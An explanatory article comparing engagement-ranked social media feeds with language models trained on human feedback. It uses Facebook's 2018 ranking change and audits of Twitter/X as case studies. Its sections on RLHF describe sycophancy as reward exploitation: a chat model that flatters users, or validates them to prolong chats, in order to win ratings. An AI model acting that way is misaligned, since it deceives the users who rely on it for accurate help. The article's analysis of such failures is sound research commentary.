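# How engagement-optimized recommenders differ from language models trained on human feedback, and what this means for noticing exploitation

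## How feeds and chat models learn from people

A recommender system, or recommender, chooses and orders existing items, such as posts or videos, for each user. It learns mainly from engagement, meaning user actions such as clicking, watching, commenting and returning. A language model writes new text in reply to what a person types. The models behind chat products like ChatGPT learn partly from people's judgments of which answer is better, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

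Training for both feeds and chat models favours whatever scores well with people, which may not be what benefits them. Critics of social media often say that feeds exploited users' attention for years before anyone recognised it. The companies had a commercial reason to continue. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because those figures represent the attention they sell to advertisers. Whether people should expect the same delay with language models depends a good deal on how each system turns human responses into a score.

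### How a feed ranks

Most large platforms use roughly the same design, which Arvind Narayanan describes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. When a user opens the app, a fast and fairly crude program narrows all the available items to a few hundred candidates. A slower model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each candidate. The ranker multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results for each candidate and sorts the candidates by their totals. The service logs what the user does with each item, and engineers retrain the slower model on the enlarged record. This kind of feedback, recorded from people using the live product, is a behavioural signal.

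In symbols, the score of item i for user u is

score(u, i) = w₁ × P₁(u, i) + w₂ × P₂(u, i) + … + wₙ × Pₙ(u, i)

where n is the number of actions that the model predicts, P₁(u, i) is the predicted probability that user u takes action 1 (say, a like) on item i, and w₁ is the weight of that action. The probabilities come from data. People at the company choose the weights.

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 15. (The numbers are invented, though Facebook also weighted comments far above likes in 2018.) The model predicts a 10% chance that the user will like post A and a 1% chance that they will comment on it. For post B, it predicts 4% and 3%.

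Post A: 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 15 = 0.25

Post B: 0.04 × 1 + 0.03 × 15 = 0.49

Post B ranks first even though it has fewer than half as many expected likes as post A. If the weight of a comment were below 3, post A would rank first. The sum does not account for why people comment, so even if post B draws comments by making readers angry, each one counts as much as 15 likes.

X (2026), formerly Twitter, documents the same weighted sum for its current For You feed. Its model, which is based on the architecture of the Grok chat model, predicts 15 actions. Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, which push down posts that the user would probably dislike. This is a safeguard, but it only works on dislike that users act on. Someone who reads an upsetting post to the end and scrolls on has given the system no negative signal, and may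 have given it a positive one, since time spent on a post is also among the 15 predictions.

The weighted sum is the core of a ranker, but a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a workshop with staff from seven major platforms. Engagement remains central because data on it is plentiful and immediate. A company may care about keeping users happy for years, but it has no good way to connect that goal to the choice of a single post, whereas it learns within seconds whether the user clicked. Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos.

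### Stated and revealed preference

Engagement is a good guide to what people want only if their behaviour reflects what they want. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes engagement-based ranking as optimisation for revealed preferences, since the ranker treats a click as evidence that the user wants the item.

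Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the For You feed than posts that matched them. This suggests that the feed shows people posts they would rather miss, but it doesn't prove it, because a person can value tolerance and still want to know what an intolerant politician has posted.

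Milli and colleagues consider a ranked feed that contains more emotional posts than the same accounts would supply in date order. The ranker may be exploiting an automatic reaction, or the user may prefer emotional posts and have no finer way to ask for them than following an account. To help tell these apart, they ask users about individual tweets, though people may answer as the kind of reader they would like to be.

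*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the problem to chatbots. Training language models for human approval relies on approval tracking a person's true interests, much as feeds rely on engagement tracking them. In Shirali's model, a deliberate part of the user decides whether to engage and an impulsive part decides for how long, while the system benefits from longer engagement. One illustration is a therapy chatbot whose validating replies prolong the conversation but delay progress. Though hypothetical, it shows that a person's behaviour can diverge from their interests even without a feed.

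### How a chat model learns from ratings

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the rest of the process into collecting preferences, fitting a reward model, and optimising the language model against it. Developers usually sample two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. This choice, a rater judgment, usually comes from a paid worker who assesses outputs outside ordinary use of the product.

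Thousands of such choices train a reward model, a second model that predicts human feedback and gives any answer a numerical score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, here in nearly the notation of *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025):

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and r(x, y) is the reward, the score of answer y to prompt x. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂. The sigmoid function σ turns any difference t between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1, and e is the constant 2.718. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. Adding 10 to the score of every answer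 to a prompt changes nothing, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. The reward model can therefore learn from a comparison which answer raters prefer, but not whether both were bad for the person asking.

The last step adjusts the language model to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) )

π is the language model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and π(·|x) is the set of probabilities π gives to all possible answers to prompt x. E is the average over prompts x from the training set and answers y that π writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has drifted from π₀. It is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over answers from π, and it equals zero when the two models give identical probabilities. The number β sets how heavily drift is penalized relative to reward, so a larger β keeps π closer to π₀. Developers need the penalty because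 the reward is, as Lambert puts it, "at best a proxy objective", and optimizing a proxy too hard leads to high scores but worse answers.

A weak penalty can turn a mild preference among raters, which hardly stands out in the stored comparisons, into a near-constant habit in the product. For this objective, the best possible π gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). If raters pick the more flattering of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time, the reward gap is about 0.41. When the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the trained model will flatter 60% of the time if β is 1, matching the raters, and about 98% of the time if β is 0.1. This example is invented, and it assumes a perfect reward model and a training run that reaches the optimum. Sorting has a comparable effect in a feed, where a small lead in score is enough to put the same post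 on top every time.

RLHF is now only one part of what Lambert describes as "post-training", which also includes imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A wrong answer to such a problem can't earn a reward by being pleasant, at least not in the way it can with a human rater. But Lambert says preference training largely shapes style and tone, which is where one would expect flattery to arise.

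### Where the two systems differ

Feeds and chat models differ most obviously in the signal they learn from. In the classic version of RLHF, the signal is offline, meaning that developers collect ratings separately and store them before training, while a feed's signal is online because it comes from live use. Feeds also have much more data. Lambert gives 33,000 prompts for the reward model of InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that set the standard recipe, far fewer than the records one heavy TikTok user leaves behind. A rater's judgment resembles a stated preference because somebody asked for it, but it is usually not the user's own, so the rater has to guess what would serve a stranger.

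This difference is now one of degree. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses "Love" reactions from a live product as a reward and cites recommender research as its foundation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to ChatGPT's rewards. *KARMA* (2026) trains a reward model to predict social media engagement, such as replies and upvotes, to try to teach a language model to "read the room", but notes that such signals may carry the biases of a platform or its users. Feeds, meanwhile, have moved toward using people's stated judgments. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already surveyed users about individual items, and some platforms use scores from paid raters. The surveys are a weak corrective so far. For example, one platform reported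 a correlation of only about 0.2 between its predictions of survey answers and the real ones.

A recommender can only choose from what people have already made, so it can promote outrage only if somebody produces it. Creators do adapt to what gets promoted. When YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked, sexualised and misleading thumbnails spread across the site. A language model can write a flattering sentence itself, tailored to one user and one question, and perhaps nobody else will ever see it. However, a researcher can give a chat model the same prompt a thousand times and read the responses.

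Lambert points out that RLHF usually treats one prompt and one answer as a complete episode, and that the answer does not determine the next prompt. This training therefore doesn't directly reward a model for changing what a user will want later. A flattering answer can still be preferred over another answer, but gradually making a user dependent would earn no extra reward. This protection weakens once developers reward whole conversations or users' live reactions.

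Finally, the effects of feeds and chat models show up in different places. Feeds are poor at predicting what individuals will engage with. According to Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok, and the power of these systems lies in their aggregate effects. Much of what a feed does is therefore a population effect, a change visible only in statistics over many users or items. A chat model can produce a conversation effect, a change in one user's beliefs, feelings or actions within an exchange, and someone who reads the transcript may be able to see the evidence.

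### Exploitation, and who notices it

Exploitation of human feedback is behaviour that raises the feedback score without serving the person, by using a weakness in how people give feedback. In language models, the best-known form is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Exploitation need not be intentional. Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of online advertisements with pictures of earwax or toenail fungus. Clicks on advertisements are so rare that if one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the system counts the advertisement as a success, and it has no record of everyone else's disgust.

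To notice exploitation, somebody has to see the behaviour, trace it to the feedback signal and show that it harms users. A case can pass one of these steps and stall at the next. Anyone who used YouTube could see its thumbnails. The company traced them to its reliance on clicks and in 2012 began to count watch time as well. According to Cunningham and colleagues, YouTube reported that clicks fell in the short term and retention rose in the long term. The evidence of harm was that people came back more after the ranking changed, but retention is a business measure and only a rough stand-in for users' welfare.

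Users see only their own feed or conversation, and a person who enjoys a flattering answer has little reason to suspect it. Even users who are suspicious have little leverage. In Shirali's model, users can steer an engagement-driven system towards their real interests only if they plan far enough ahead, giving up tempting content now for better recommendations later. If they don't, the system steers them instead, although even a small deliberate signal, such as one extra click, makes their task much easier.

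Developers have the logs and can run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a live product and compare their behaviour. But the tests they use to decide on a launch typically last one or two weeks. Cunningham and colleagues report a Facebook experiment that removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, chiefly those that demoted clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements. The group was seeing about 0.4% more posts after a month, but was less active than other users after two years. A team that looked only at the first result would have concluded that clickbait was good for the product. Attitudes are even harder to track, because changes in ranking seldom affect measures such as well-being or polarisation enough for an ordinary experiment to detect.

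Outside researchers usually don't have access to a feed's logs or experiments. When Twitter released its ranking code in 2023, Narayanan observed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the trained models and user data were missing for privacy reasons, and that the weights were not in the code, so Twitter had to publish them separately. X's 2026 release is an improvement because it includes a small trained model that anyone can run, but outsiders still can't use it to learn how the feed affects its readers. Outsiders can test a finished chat model directly, but they rarely see the ratings or the reward model used to train it, so they may establish that it flatters users long before they can establish why.

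## Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook changed the ranking of its News Feed, the list of posts users see on opening the app, to favour what the company called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the ranker would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and rank them higher. Posts from friends and family would replace some of those from publishers and businesses. Mosseri also promised to keep demoting "engagement bait", meaning posts that goad people into commenting.

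Much of what outsiders know about the results comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to US regulators and Congress in 2021. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article that draws on these documents, describes two motives for the change. In public, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cited research that watching passively is worse for well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected time on Facebook to fall. Inside the company, staff worried that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that people were writing fewer posts of their own.

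### What the formula rewarded

Facebook's staff put together the first version in little over a month. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN Business report, describes a note from December 2017 on how they chose the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also studied experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many new posts people would write in response. The weights therefore partly reflected what would get people to post more. They came out as follows:

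| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction (love, haha, wow, sad or angry) | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

These are Metz's figures. Hagey and Horwitz give the same points for likes, reactions, comments and reshares, but 30 for an event RSVP. A comment was "significant" if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, so an insult could get as many points as a kind comment. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If close friends counted in full, a significant comment from a stranger was worth 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, nine times a close friend's like. Staff used the points to measure the success of the change and arranged the feed to produce as many as possible.

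Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction from five likes in 2017 to four in 2018, one and a half in 2020, and then to zero that September, according to the Washington Post report *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). Until that last cut, every emoji reaction had the same weight. In *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, Techdirt objected to the Post's headline because Facebook had favoured all the new emojis, not just anger.

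The objection is fair about intent, but equal weights were a large part of the problem, because an angry face raised a post's feedback score even when the reader wanted less of something. Merrill and Oremus report that Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click it to show dislike, even though a click made Facebook show them more of the same.

### Who noticed what, and when

The public had some early indications. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019) reported figures from NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media, and described an angry news feed dominated by Fox News. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) appeared more than a year before the leaked documents. The table compares these reports with what people inside the company knew.

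| Date | Event | Stage of noticing, and by whom | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | An employee warns that the reaction weights could favour "controversial" posts | Staff predict the problem but cannot yet see it | Merrill and Oremus |
| January 2018 | Facebook announces the change | None | Mosseri |
| Summer 2018 | In repeated surveys, many users say their feeds have got worse | Company data scientists see a decline | Hagey and Horwitz |
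| Autumn 2018 | BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complains that divisive posts are going viral | A publisher sees the behaviour and blames the ranking | Hagey and Horwitz |
| November 2018 | A memo links negative comments to extra clicks at BuzzFeed and other publishers | Staff begin to trace the behaviour to the signal | Metz |
| March 2019 | NewsWhip's figures appear | Outside analysts see the behaviour and suspect the cause | Nieman Lab |
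| April 2019 | Researchers record complaints from European parties; a data scientist proposes limits on resharing | Parties and staff trace the behaviour to the ranking and allege harm | Hagey and Horwitz |
| Spring 2020 | Facebook removes one reshare term for civic and health posts, after tests reduce false content | Staff confirm part of the cause by experiment | Hagey and Horwitz |
| September 2020 | The angry reaction falls to zero, and users receive less misinformation and disturbing content | Staff confirm another part, with indirect evidence of harm | Merrill and Oremus |
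| September and October 2021 | The Journal, then a group of 17 news organisations, report on the documents | The public can trace the cause; harm remains in dispute | Metz |

People inside Facebook suspected the flaw before launch and had a memo about it ten months afterwards. The public did not see the documents until three years and eight months after launch. This case is mainly a warning about how long outsiders can take to notice a flaw, and how long a company can take to act on what its staff already know.

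There were reasons to discount the early complaints. BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had an interest in blaming the ranking. Republican leaders also complained to Facebook in June 2018, but about a different issue. Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was a cover for limiting conservative content.

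Facebook found in tests in August 2018 that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. According to a 2019 internal note quoted by Metz, the change was "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, while Metz's note records more time looking at the News Feed, which may be a different measure. By early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that MSI no longer helped to increase the number of sessions, which weakened the business case for the change.

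Facebook took longer to fix the problem than to diagnose it. The term that it removed for civic and health posts, "downstream MSI", raised a post's ranking if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on or share it. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, proposed removing the term more widely. Her memo records that Zuckerberg was open to testing the change but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", which meant that a fix for the suspect metric could not materially lower that metric.

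Other proposals failed because executives feared criticism. Staff wanted to give the emojis different weights in 2019, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute, and an employee later wrote that it had chosen caution over distinguishing between emotions. According to Gizmodo, fear of appearing biased against conservatives comes up repeatedly in internal papers as the reason for such decisions, and in August 2019 Facebook dropped an update meant to favour high-quality news. When the company finally set the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found no effect on users' activity, so the loss of engagement that executives had feared did not occur, at least for that fix.

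In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares on political posts. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, a 2025 study, describes this change as part of a wider move away from news and civic content. That move may have left people less informed, since the study cites evidence that seeing news increases people's knowledge and reduces their misperceptions.

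### Why single posts looked ordinary

Peretti's example was a BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. A moderator who read the list would have found an ordinary, mildly provocative joke, and nothing in it to show that Facebook had ranked it above a video about animals because of the arguments in the comments.

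Provocation also predated the 2018 change. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2017 report that highly political publishers were already good at making their readers angry. Facebook's employees did not write the posts, and the ranker changed only how often people saw them. To detect the effect on the mix of posts people saw, somebody had to compare that mix before and after the change, or between users with different versions of the ranking.

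According to a 2020 company document cited by Merrill and Oremus, Facebook posts received 429 million angry reactions and 63 billion likes a week. At five points each, the angry reactions would amount to about 2.1 billion points, some 3% of what the likes contributed, so anyone looking at the whole feed could have dismissed them as negligible. But when data scientists separated posts by type, they found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news.

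Demoting individual posts did not reliably work either. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that ranking scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Facebook's usual demotion could cut a score in half, which would still leave those posts at the top of the feed.

Some staff therefore turned to remedies that did not depend on a post's content. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal note, sets out a one-month test in countries outside the United States that the company considered at risk of violence. One group would see fewer posts that were spreading quickly through a chain of reshares. Another would see fewer posts that had already been reshared two or more times in a chain, and for a third, Facebook would remove the downstream term from all content. The note favors such "content-agnostic" measures partly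 because the program that labelled posts as civic missed many civic posts in these countries. It also reports that limits on repeated reshares had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

### How authors adapted

The new ranking changed what people wrote as well as what they saw. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "ultimately 'you use what works'". Peretti described similar pressure on his staff to "make bad content or underperform".

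This creates a feedback loop through the parties that supply posts. Attacks draw comments, which have a high weight in the ranking, so attacks reach more people. Parties see this in their figures and write more attacks, so the ranker selects from a more hostile set of posts. Each party can regret the result and still have a reason to continue, because it will lose reach to its rivals if it stops.

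Ordinary users may have adapted too, though less obviously. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* describes a May 2018 presentation in which an employee argued that ranking gives people little reason to turn down a friend request, since the feed will hide a dull friend's posts anyway. As a result, the employee argued, people add friends they barely know, and bad content can spread further. Other employees disagreed in the comments.

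The evidence that authors adapted to the change comes largely from their own accounts, and they had an interest in blaming Facebook. Outside statistics are suggestive but weak. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, which would have raised tempers under any ranking. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local party pages in the United States, which found that total shares of Republican posts doubled relative to Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, even though Democrats posted more often. The researchers said they could not establish the cause without access to the algorithm.

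A chat model writes its own answers, so it has no suppliers who could adapt their content in this way. This removes one way for the problem to grow, but it also removes a source of warnings. Publishers and political parties could see the new incentive in their traffic figures and had enough at stake to complain to Facebook, while a chat model's users have no such figures.

### Facebook's reply and the dispute over harm

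Facebook denied that the change had caused the divisions its critics described. Its spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades, since long before Facebook existed. A spokeswoman told CNN Business that MSI was not a "sea change" because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares, and that Facebook had run three tests on users before launch. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to deal with such exploits.

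In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of Facebook's integrity staff argues that the company's internal "posting culture" makes the documents easy to misread. An employee's message board post may be a well-tested finding or an opening position in an argument, and the two can look alike when quoted in a newspaper.

Some of the evidence is more than opinion. Users told surveyors that their feeds had got worse, and other research found that people consistently disliked receiving angry reactions to their own posts. The change in September 2020 reduced users' exposure to misinformation and graphic violence. Together, these findings make a reasonably good case that the old weights had given people material they valued less. Supporting the larger claim, that the ranking made people more hostile to their political opponents, would take evidence about attitudes, and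 the documents contain little beyond the worries of parties and staff.

### The 2020 election experiments

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess et al., 2023) looked for such evidence during the 2020 US election. For three months, some consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw the newest posts first, while others kept the usual ranking. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil language.

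The experiment found no significant difference in polarisation, either over political issues or in feelings towards the other side, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. It also found no significant difference in political knowledge or turnout. A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes specified in advance.

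These results count against the idea that a different feed would quickly make an individual less partisan. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, solomonmg goes further, arguing that they give no support to the "filter bubble" theory, in which ranking isolates people among those who agree with them. Users saw more political content from like-minded sources in the chronological feed than under the usual ranking.

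Critics have questioned how far the null result extends. Three months may be too short to change political feelings formed over many years. India Education Diary's *UMass Amherst-Led Team Challenges Claims About Facebook's Algorithm and Election Misinformation* describes a critique showing that Meta, Facebook's parent company, temporarily introduced a stricter news algorithm during the study, which affected the feed used for comparison. This mainly undermines the finding about untrustworthy news. But Facebook had also stopped counting angry reactions that September, so the usual ranking in the experiment was no longer the one that Peretti and the parties had complained about.

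A deeper difficulty is that the experiment could not capture how ranking changes what people produce, as Milli and colleagues point out. A user who switched to a chronological feed in late 2020 still read posts from parties and publishers that had spent more than two years learning which posts ranked well. If the ranking had made posts angrier overall, both groups would have received the angrier posts, and the comparison would have missed that part of the effect. Facebook's own planned test of reshare limits had the same limitation, because it applied each remedy to about 1% of users, far too few for a party to change what it wrote.

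## An outside audit of Twitter's feed

Facebook's staff could compare two rankings because they controlled both. Outsiders could make a similar comparison at Twitter, which let users switch between its ranked feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected both feeds for 806 American users and asked them about every tweet. The researchers wanted to know whether a feed ranked by predicted engagement also gives users what they say they want.

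### How the audit worked

Each participant installed a Chrome extension that copied the first ten tweets of their ranked feed, covering the page as it worked so that nobody read the tweets early. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's API to fetch the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. They left out advertisements, shuffled the two sets together and asked the participant the same questions about each tweet.

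Participants judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy a tweet's author was, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered it political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side and how it changed their feelings about the left and the right. Finally, they gave their stated preference by answering "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked if they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

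The survey took about half an hour and paid $10. People could take part in up to four rounds over 17 days. The team had registered its hypotheses in advance. It planned to collect 2,000 pairs of feeds but ran out of money after 1,730.

### What the ranker changed

Milli and colleagues give their results in standard deviations, which measure how much people differ from one another. They first averaged each participant's answers about the chronological tweets. The standard deviation is the typical spread of those averages across participants, and the effect of ranking is

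effect = (average for ranked feed − average for chronological feed) / standard deviation of the chronological averages

Participants scored an author's anger from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). Ranking raised the average score by about 0.19 points, and the standard deviation was about 0.40 points, so the effect was 0.47. In other words, ranking moved the average feed by nearly half of the usual difference between one person's chronological feed and another's. The main results were:

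| Measure | Effect of ranking, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | 0.47 |
| Anger felt by readers | 0.27 |
| Partisanship (distance from the political centre) | 0.24 |
| Out-group animosity (hostility to the other political side) | 0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Stated preference, all tweets | 0.06 |
| Stated preference, political tweets | −0.18 |

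An individual user would have had trouble noticing even the largest of these effects. Some anger appeared in 18% of tweets in the chronological feed and 26% in the ranked feed, a difference of less than one tweet in ten. The two feeds had about the same number of political tweets, but 62% of those in the ranked feed expressed some anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed.

The stated preferences are the most informative result. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so judged by behaviour it was better. When asked, participants liked its tweets only slightly more overall, and they liked its political tweets less. On a scale from −1 for "no" to 1 for "yes", political tweets averaged 0.47 in the ranked feed and 0.52 in the chronological feed, which is what participants would have seen without the ranker. They still wanted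 more of the ranked feed's political tweets than they rejected, so it was hardly showing them mostly political tweets they disliked. But anyone who looked only at the average for all tweets would have seen a small gain and missed the decline for political ones.

The researchers had expected ranking to make readers happier and less angry, since companies keep the changes that bring people back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. To check whether participants' politics had biased their judgments of the tweets, the team asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, the same questions about the tweets' content and got broadly similar results.

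Replies may be one reason behaviour and stated preference diverge. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of the study that compared the values of 715 X users with their feeds. It uses a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when the order is reversed. Users' values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the ranker promoted. Democrats tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, but to reply slightly more to posts that conflicted with them. People often reply to argue, and Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like.

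That explanation is plausible and resembles what happened with comments on Facebook. But it is based on 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and nobody has yet tested it by experiment. The same study has firmer evidence on whether users notice. When asked which values the feed promoted, both Democrats and Republicans gave answers mildly in line with their own values, so they thought the feed suited them better than it did.

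### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also tried a feed based on stated preferences. They scored the roughly 20 tweets that each participant had judged, giving 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed had less anger, sadness, anxiety and out-group animosity, and more happiness.

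However, almost all of the drop in animosity came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before, and the new feed showed fewer tweets from political opponents. People who choose tweets one by one seem mostly to avoid those that attack their own side. The new feed also didn't differ significantly from Twitter's in how it made readers feel about either side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a great deal without favouring the reader's own side, but that version relies on the researchers' view of what is good for people as well as the users' own.

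The pool was very small for such a test. Twitter had already picked about half of its tweets for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose. A platform with thousands of candidate tweets might get a different result.

### What a snapshot misses

The audit compared feeds at one moment, so it can't show whether the effects lasted. Participants came from a paid survey site and were willing to install an extension. They were younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more often Democrats (56%, compared with 43%). They also considered each tweet in turn, which people don't usually do when scrolling.

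The month was also unusual. Tweets by Elon Musk, who had bought the company in 2022, appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones. No other account gained more than 144 appearances. The newsletter Platformer reported at the time that Twitter had added code to boost his tweets, which Musk denied. If the report was right, some of what the audit measured resulted from an owner's decision, not from predicted engagement.

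The chronological feed has its own bias towards accounts that post often. Reuters appeared 532 times there and only 14 times in the ranked feeds. Ranking also influences whom people follow, and their follows determine what the chronological feed contains. Part of the ranker's effect may therefore have been present in both feeds, and comparing them could not detect that part.

### Later experiments on X

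Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) show in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that this last problem is real. In the summer of 2023, around the time Twitter became X, they randomly assigned users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. About a quarter of these had been using the chronological feed beforehand. In that group, 11.7% of the users moved to the ranked feed followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those kept on the chronological feed.

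Switching to the ranked feed also shifted people's political opinions. Of those who switched, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who did not. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, perhaps because they kept following the accounts they had found through the ranker. This could help explain why the 2020 election experiments, which only switched ranking off, found no such effect. Another possibility is that people who choose a chronological feed react differently to ranking. The experiment is better evidence of influence than of exploitation, because a change of opinion is not in itself harmful.

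Neither switch changed affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other party's supporters. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-day experiment that did change it, by altering the ranked feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension sent each user's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of them counted as hostile. After leaving feeds unchanged for three days, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some users and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

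The 2024 preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* reports results on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Users who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and users who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change to about three years of the long-term trend in affective polarization in the United States. That comparison makes the effect sound more certain than it is, because the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 0.15 to 4.06. Anger also changed by about 5 points out of 100 in surveys within the feed, but these changes had faded by the final survey.

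Differences in how much exposure to hostile posts changed probably explain much of the gap between this result and Gauthier and colleagues' result. Piccardi and colleagues cut that exposure by 91%. Milli and colleagues' audit, which used a looser definition of hostility, found hostility in 8.5% of tweets in one feed and 11.6% in the other, a difference of only about 3 percentage points. So X's ranker may add too little hostility to change how people feel about the other party within weeks, even though removing nearly all of it does have an effect.

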